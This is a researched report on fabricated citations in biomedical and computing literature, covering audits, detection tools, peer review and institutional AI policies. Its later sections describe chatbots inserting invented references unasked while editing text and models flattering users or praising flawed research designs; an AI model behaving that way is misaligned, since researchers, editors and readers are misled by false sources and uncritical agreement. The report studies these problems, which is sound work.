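Maxim Topaz, a researcher in medical AI at Columbia University, began his audit after nearly publishing a fabricated reference. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every citation. The journal's editor still found a fabricated one that the chatbot had inserted.

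Topaz and colleagues examined 2.47 million papers that appeared in the open-access part of PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Many references in the archive carry an identifier that points to a database record. A program fetched that record and compared it with the reference as printed. If the two did not match, and filters had ruled out harmless causes such as an abbreviated title, the program searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. References found in none of the four counted as fabricated.

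The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, but in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked did not exist.

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. Reviews also have longer reference lists, so the higher rate does not show that their authors were more careless. An invented reference matters more in a review, because other researchers and clinical guideline writers rely on reviews.

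The team tested the program on 500 records. It was right about 91% of the references it classed as fabricated, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be real. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, calls the findings serious but says the letter leaves out many details of the method.

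### Why the two biomedical estimates differ

Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. If 0.27% of these are fabricated, 10,000 papers contain about 1,400 fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues report 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for early 2026, about one twenty-fourth as many.

The dates do not explain the gap between the two estimates. Both teams found that the problem was growing, but the higher estimate is for August 2025, several months before the lower one. Topaz and colleagues reported 51.3 per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025, so comparing estimates for the same month would probably widen the gap.

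Coverage could explain much more, because Topaz and colleagues started with 125.6 million references but could check only the 97.1 million that carried an identifier. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists this exclusion among the audit's limitations. The limitation is serious because a paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could find an invented reference only if it carried a false identifier or one that belonged to another paper. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggests that publishers' software often attaches another paper's identifier by matching an invented title to a similar real one.

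The excluded references amount to about 11.5 per paper, or 115,000 per 10,000 papers. To account for the whole gap, about 1,330 of them, slightly more than 1%, would have to be fabricated. That is about 80 times the rate among references with identifiers, but a large difference is likely if most fabricated references have no identifier.

The two methods also differ in strictness. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if it failed every check, so their filters may have discarded many fabricated ones. They measured how often the program was right when it flagged a reference, but not how many fabricated references it missed. Zhao and colleagues did not confirm individual cases, so their estimate includes any rise in unmatched references that had another cause. In PubMed Central, the excess they attribute to models is only 0.27% of references, so a small drop in database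 coverage of recent works could account for a substantial part of it.

False matches lower both estimates. A text-matching program may accept an invented title that closely resembles a real one. Zhao and colleagues also count a title as real if several papers cite it, so a fabricated reference copied from paper to paper can pass.

The gap is smaller when measured in papers. In each of the four collections, the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by about 200 per 10,000 or more. The *Lancet* figure is one paper in 277, or about 36 per 10,000.

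The *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum. The higher estimate may be closer to the truth, but it depends on an assumption about what would have happened without language models. Checking 2,000 of the excluded references from recent papers by hand would help settle the matter. The check should find about 23 fabricated references if missing identifiers explain the whole gap, and probably none if the excluded references are no worse than the others.

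### Conference papers

Audits of conferences are smaller, so people can check the suspicious references by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three major conferences in computational linguistics. The share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 (20 papers) to 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers), and was 3.7% at the last conference of 2025. These are minimum figures, because the search mainly covered references to papers from the same conferences or on arXiv. The references counted as fabricated include some that resemble a real paper but have at least two important details wrong.

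*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. An average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid reference between 2020 and 2024, and 1.61% did in 2025. The rate was already near or above 0.8% before ChatGPT, so an untraceable reference is not in itself a sign of AI. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, apparently because a conference website's citation button supplied it.

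*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) searched papers on the teaching of computing and confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 of them, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main symposium, the number of these references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. One careless author could change such small numbers a great deal, since a single paper at another conference contained seven of the 30.

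Of the 30 references, 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least some invented or wrongly credited authors. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a well-known paper on AI and programming, but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Audits that check only titles, such as those by Zhao and Xu and their colleagues, would accept all 17.

Results for the same conference can differ depending on which references a study counts as fabricated. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analyses 100 fabricated references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Those 53 papers are about 1% of the papers it accepted. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that about 5% of that year's NeurIPS papers contain two or more "likely hallucinated" references, but they also count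 real titles with substantially wrong author lists.

### What detection tools miss and wrongly flag

When people check what a program has flagged, they usually find that most of it is real. The table compares four audits. The last row is the first version of a study of 50 survey papers about language models, which its author has since corrected in İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

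| Audit | Flagged by program | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 (29%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 (10%) |
| Denny and colleagues | 464 references | 30 (6%) |
| İlter, first version | 939 references | 0 |

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in the survey papers could not be traced. But the program that read the references from PDF files often lost the space between an identifier and the next word, then treated the combined text as an invented identifier. It also mistook pieces of tables for references and found no references in 16 of the papers.

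After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the audit using the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Eleven of them were in two papers, so the rate could easily be different in another set of 50 papers. PDF extraction errors are less of a threat to the estimates by Zhao and colleagues. They also read some references from PDFs, but subtracting the earlier rate removes extraction errors that stayed constant.

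The 13 references were hard for a program to detect. Nine mixed real and invented details, and two of those had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them. Comparing author names flagged only two of the nine, partly because an altered title often did not lead to the real paper.

Authors and editors can now use several free checking tools. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked all the references by hand and found 33 with problems, ranging from works they could not trace to wrong DOIs.

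| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Almost a third of the references in this test had problems, which is far more than in a typical paper. If a thesis had 100 references and one was fabricated, then at these rates RefChecker would almost certainly flag it, along with about 50 real ones. HalluCiteChecker would flag about 28 real ones and have only a 55% chance of catching the fabricated one. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but none of the tools can replace a person who looks up the flagged references.

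Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker for their audit and rechecked doubtful cases with a web search. RefChecker's performance in this test is a reason for caution about the audit's 5% estimate, although Badalova and Mayr counted a wider range of problems and may have used different settings.

Papers with several flagged references were more likely to contain a fabricated one than papers with a single flag. When the program used by Sakai and colleagues flagged one reference in a paper, only 5% of such papers contained a fabricated reference. The figure was 61% for papers with four flags and 100% for those with nine or more. An editor with little time could start with the most flagged papers, but stopping there would miss many others, because about two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags.

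Fabricated references also appear in the databases people use to check citations. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, and another article had already cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, which exist only because other papers cite them. A search result is therefore weaker evidence that a paper exists than the paper itself or its page on the publisher's site.

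### Moderation and peer review

Moderators, with help from automated screening, decide which manuscripts appear on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references passed moderation.

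Both results can be true because moderators reject only a small share of the manuscripts they receive. On these figures, rejected manuscripts would contain about 5% of all references but 20% of the hallucinated ones. Moderators were not checking reference lists systematically, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults.

Journals also let most of the errors through. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The figure leaves out papers that journals rejected, so it understates how many such references peer review keeps out of the literature.

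A journal's prestige offers limited protection against hallucinated references. They were most common in the tenth of biomedical journals with the lowest impact and least common in the tenth with the highest, but among the tenths in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Reviewers seldom look for this kind of error. Of the 30 reviewers surveyed by Xu and colleagues, 77% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fabricated one. A thorough check also takes a lot of work. The team's program flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people needed about a month to review them. The 53 NeurIPS papers had each passed three to five reviewers. A dedicated check can catch what reviewers miss. ACL, the main association for computational linguistics, found citations to non-existent works in over 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference.

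### Causes, consequences and misused sources

Readers cannot tell from a fabricated reference who or what invented it. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, as possible causes. In one surgical journal, the same two people co-authored 11 papers in a single year, which together contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects. This is consistent with a paper mill, although paper mills may also use language models. Authors can also copy a false entry from a database or another paper without using AI. The rise since 2024 is good evidence that language models have increased the number of fabricated references, but not that any particular author used one.

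A fabricated reference also does not show that a paper's findings are wrong. An invented source for a familiar remark in an introduction does not affect the experiment, but an invented trial in a review can change the review's conclusion. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit was "simplistic" because it did not separate these cases. Topaz also said that his team had not followed what happened to patients, so the audit cannot measure medical harm.

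The largest omission from these audits is the misuse of real sources. If a paper cites a real study for a claim that does not appear in it, every audit will pass the reference. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than fabrication and harder to detect. It is also much older than language models. According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four medical journal references. Many of those errors are minor, but the rate is about 90 times the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues attribute to hallucination in PubMed Central.

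## Surveys, case reports and the rules institutions have adopted

Audits can show that a reference does not exist, but not whether the person who cited it tried to check it. Xu and colleagues asked researchers about this in an anonymous survey alongside their audit of conference papers. They recruited people through social media and by emailing 300 randomly chosen authors and committee members from the eight conferences. Of the 94 people whose answers they kept, 41.5% said they pasted in BibTeX entries, which are ready-made references in a common format, without checking them.

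Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and people who answer a call on social media are not a random sample. Xu and colleagues excluded three other respondents who claimed both to paste references unchecked and to verify every field. This removes careless answers, but not answers from people who consistently overstate how much they check.

### Why a reported check is weak evidence

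In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and then surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The survey respondents had all published at CHI 2026 or AAAI 2026, leading conferences on human–computer interaction and AI. The interviewees generally treated citations as less important than other parts of a paper and checked only some of them. Survey respondents' checking habits varied with how trustworthy they thought the citations were. Such impressions are unreliable because fabricated references often list prominent researchers as authors.

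Students know that models make mistakes. In 2026, Duke University Libraries reported on a 2025 survey of Duke students, in which 94% believed that generative AI's accuracy varies significantly between subjects and 90% wanted tools to be more open about their limitations. Even so, 80% expected AI to personalise their learning within five years. Two students ran the survey, and the library gives no sample size or response rate. Students who know that accuracy varies may still not check a particular answer, and beginners may not know in which subjects AI is less accurate.

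People who say they check their references may mean that they clicked a link, found the title in a database or read the paper. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate by Simkin and a co-author that 80% of authors had not read the full text of the papers they cited. Some people may also ask a chatbot to check their references. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. With web search, the models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

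### Errors that got past a check

Maxim Topaz, whose near miss led to the *Lancet* audit, could truthfully have said in a survey that he checked his references. He told 林 that a reference his chatbot had invented survived several rounds of revision and checking. Fortune (2026) reports that the journal queried the reference a few weeks after he submitted the paper, while CBS News reports that the reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

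These accounts do not establish whether the tool added the reference before or after his last check. If it was added afterwards, a more careful check would not have helped. Authors can guard against this by comparing the reference list before and after every edit a model makes, and looking up any entry that is new or changed. An ordinary file-comparison program can make the comparison in seconds.

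Editors, like authors, can publish fake references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial that credited non-existent papers to two real scholars, Skrentny and Cantwell. Skrentny said he had never published in or submitted to the journal named in the reference. The editorial also cited real articles under the wrong authors, and some of its links led to other people's work.

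In another case, a librarian looked up all 14 references in a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* and found that 12 did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch that the references were a mistake and supplied two replacement lists, the first of which contained more non-existent works. Editors therefore have to check a correction as thoroughly as the original.

Such cases show that expertise, editorial experience and a sincere attempt to check are not enough to prevent errors. They cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is, because they come to light only when somebody notices the error.

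### What arXiv requires

arXiv allows authors to use language models but requires them to report significant use. Its moderation rules, quoted in *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing*, make each author fully responsible for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Gault (2026) lists four further restrictions in about a year:

- In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review.
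- In January 2026, it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address had previously been enough.
- In May 2026, it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output.
- In October 2026, it limited each researcher to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time.

arXiv's ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments as examples, 404 Media reported. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich announced the ban in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. According to Tay's summary, after the ban an author must get every paper through peer review elsewhere before posting it on arXiv.

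Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version of the ban to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said that arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work only in some cases, and would typically lift the condition after three such papers. He also described the ban as enforcement of existing policy. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection program and readers' complaints. It normally holds responsible every co-author who agreed to be listed. In a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the main sanction to the collaboration and might suspend the person who posted the paper.

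### Conferences, publishers and universities

A conference run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a page titled *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, which allows authors to use AI to create content if they disclose it fully. Its sample acknowledgement includes citations among the things that ChatGPT might have generated. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower rule in ACM's 2026 policy, which requires disclosure of AI used in the research itself but not of AI used only to help with writing. The conference page appears to quote older wording. Under the newer rule, an author in Topaz's position would have had nothing to disclose, because Topaz used the tool only to polish his text.

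Fang and colleagues found that the 2026 reviewer guidelines of CHI, CSCW, AAAI, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML give reviewers little help with citations. Most ask reviewers to consider how a paper relates to earlier work, but only ICLR's encourage them to look up the works the paper cites. None explain how to judge whether a citation supports the claim it is attached to.

That omission matters because a misused source can do more harm than an invented one. Fang and colleagues give the example of a 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. More than 1,700 works have cited it, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. This misuse did not involve a language model, and a rule against fabricated references would not have caught it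 because the letter is real.

Publishers hold authors responsible for accuracy. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* makes every co-author accountable for ensuring that questions about accuracy are investigated and resolved. JCOM, the *Journal of Science Communication*, tells authors to take full responsibility and asks reviewers to be especially vigilant, but adds that peer review is "not designed to function as a forensic audit of reference lists". This is realistic, given that the average CHI paper now has more than 80 citations, up from about 15 in the 1980s, according to Fang and colleagues. At five minutes each, checking all of them would take a reviewer nearly seven hours.

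Universities often leave the details of AI rules to individual teachers. The University of Kentucky's *2025 Guidelines and Recommendations for Generative AI in Instructional Contexts* (2023, revised 2025) lets instructors choose anything from a complete ban to free use, and advises them to state the consequences of misuse. It calls verification a critical part of informed use, and recommends that students record the tool, model, date and purpose where a course permits AI.

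Duke University Libraries gives students advice instead of rules. Its 2026 post explains why models hallucinate and tells students to double-check anything that seems off. This advice gives beginners little protection, because a fabricated reference usually looks normal.

| Institution | Main requirement or advice | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Report significant use and check all output, or face a one-year ban | Hallucination |
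| ACM, 2026 policy | Disclose AI used in the research | None directly, but readers know where to look for errors |
| Elsevier | Every co-author answers for accuracy | Hallucination |
| JCOM | Authors take responsibility and reviewers stay vigilant | Hallucination |
| University of Kentucky | Verify output and record the model and date | Hallucination and, in part, changes to the model |
| Duke University Libraries | Double-check output and understand why models flatter | Hallucination and sycophancy |

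### Why sycophancy is hard to regulate

Most of these requirements concern the finished text. Readers can look up a fabricated reference, but they cannot tell from the paper that a model failed to point out a problem. If a model praises a flawed research design, the author may write a paper in which every sentence is accurate and every source is real. The paper would comply with arXiv's and Elsevier's rules, and disclosing the use of a chatbot would not reveal what the chatbot had failed to mention.

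Duke's library addresses sycophancy directly by telling students that models trained on human feedback have learned that people like a "digital Yes Man". Kentucky's list of risks covers privacy; accuracy; learning; and ethics, bias and access, but not a model's tendency to agree with its user. The list does include a warning that a tool's performance may change over time and without notice, which is one reason to record the date of use.

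A university has more control over the tools it provides than over its students' private conversations with chatbots. It could require any tutor it buys or builds to have a system prompt instructing it not to capitulate, and test the tutor with wrong answers before each term. Pulipaka and colleagues found that such prompts reduced sycophancy in all eight models they tested, so there is better evidence for requiring such prompts than for giving students a general warning.

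### Reporting studies that use a model

Non-determinism is a particular problem for studies in which a model labels data, judges quality or stands in for human participants. Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, have written guidelines for such studies in software engineering, last revised in June 2026. They advise researchers to:

- declare that they used a model and what it did;
- report its version, settings and any customisation;
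- document the prompts and the system around the model;
- provide logs of the sessions;
- use suitable baselines, benchmarks and measures;
- include an open model as a baseline;
- validate the outputs against human judgement;
- state the study's limitations and what they did about them.

Which of these are requirements and which are recommendations depends on the type of study.

Researchers should report the version and settings because a small change can alter the results. Baltes and colleagues cite research in which prompt format alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Because providers can change or retire a model, researchers should also give the dates of the runs and share the saved outputs. An open model lets others repeat the labelling as well as the analysis, although its results may differ from those of the commercial model.

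For example, a study that used a model to label 10,000 posts might report the exact model name, the dates of the runs, the reasoning effort and the full prompt. It might also report that three runs agreed with a kappa of 0.91, that a second wording of the prompt changed the main estimate by 4 points, and that two people independently coded 400 of the posts. The files would include every label from every run and labels from an open model. The effect of the second wording is probably more informative than the agreement between runs, as it was in the study of tweets by Reiter and colleagues.

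This mainly takes people's time. Two coders who each label 400 posts, at a minute per post, spend over 13 hours in total. Navarro and colleagues, who wrote guidelines for research on human–computer interaction, give more weight to authors' time, costs and page limits, and would have them report only the prompts central to their claims. Baltes and colleagues prefer fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. Page limits are a weak reason to leave out prompts that could go in a supplementary file, but privacy is a stronger one because logs from an interview study may identify the people interviewed.

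Some qualitative researchers would reject the comparison with human coders. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that, from an interpretivist perspective, comparing one analyst's reading with another's cannot measure the quality of either. This objection is reasonable when the aim is to develop an interpretation, but it has less force when a study reports that 31% of posts are hostile, because readers need to know whether people would have counted the same posts.

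### False accusations and other objections

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in his audit, because even a low error rate produces many of them when a program checks millions of references. The same applies to screening new papers. Suppose that 1% of 40,000 monthly submissions contain a fabricated reference, and that a program catches 90% of those papers but also flags 1% of the sound ones. It would flag 360 papers with a fabricated reference and 396 without one, so more than half of the flagged authors would have done nothing wrong.

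arXiv's demand for incontrovertible evidence should protect most of them. But a non-existent reference proves neither that a language model produced it nor that the authors failed to check. If Topaz had posted his commentary on arXiv under the present rule, the reference could have earned him a year's ban.

Programs that claim to detect AI writing offer even weaker grounds for punishment, because they don't identify a specific error that a third party can confirm. A teacher who suspects a fabricated reference can at least ask the student for the source. Kentucky's guidelines describe the research on the effectiveness of these programs as mixed and warn that they can flag work that students wrote themselves.

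Enforcement also takes money and work. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Sigurðsson said that there are plenty of possible tools, but they take a lot of work to test and install and soon go out of date. Topaz wants journals to check references automatically before peer review. He considers the technology ready and says that the obstacles are money and publishers' established practices.

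Restrictions on whole categories of paper also affect careful authors. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, estimated how many arXiv papers were AI-generated and found a higher proportion among review papers. But there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds, which the restriction on reviews would not cover. The restriction could also exclude half of the papers in one field, Computers and Society.

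Avasthi (2026) raises a different objection to the monthly limit, arguing that it ties the amount of science on arXiv to its moderators' available time, even though AI tools now let people produce real results much faster. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what good practice should be and improves its moderation. The 40,363 submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, so leaving the rules unchanged would also have delayed careful authors' papers.

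### Have the rules changed behaviour?

The early evidence on the limit is discouraging but weak. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month the limit applied, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of about 2.8% over the previous two years. However, one month is a short trial, and submissions vary with the season. The total is also a poor measure of success, because arXiv was targeting a small group of authors who submit many weak papers. Better measures would be the number of submissions from that group and how long other authors waited.

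Disclosure rules seem to have had little effect. HKUST Library cites a report from August 2025 that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of language-model use, while only two of 200 papers checked by hand disclosed it. If the 200 were a random sample, about 44 would have shown such signs, so roughly one in 20 of those disclosed it. Some authors who disclosed nothing may have used a model only for minor editing, which not every rule covers.

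Journals have been slow to act on errors already published. Topaz told 林 that 98.4% of the papers in which his team found fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted at the time of the audit. He thinks cleaning up the existing literature will be harder than screening new papers, because no institution wants to take charge of it.

The reporting guidelines for model-based studies are too new to test fairly, but Baltes and colleagues describe an earlier examination that can serve as a baseline. It covered 85 papers that two software engineering conferences published in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with supporting files. Only five sets of files were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the published results. Repeating the examination with papers from 2027 would show whether authors had begun to supply what others need to reproduce their results.

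A similar comparison could test whether arXiv's ban has worked. The estimates by Zhao and colleagues end in 2025, before arXiv announced the ban. If the share of fabricated references has since fallen on arXiv but not on bioRxiv or SSRN, the ban probably contributed. If it has fallen equally on all three, better models and checking tools are a more likely explanation.
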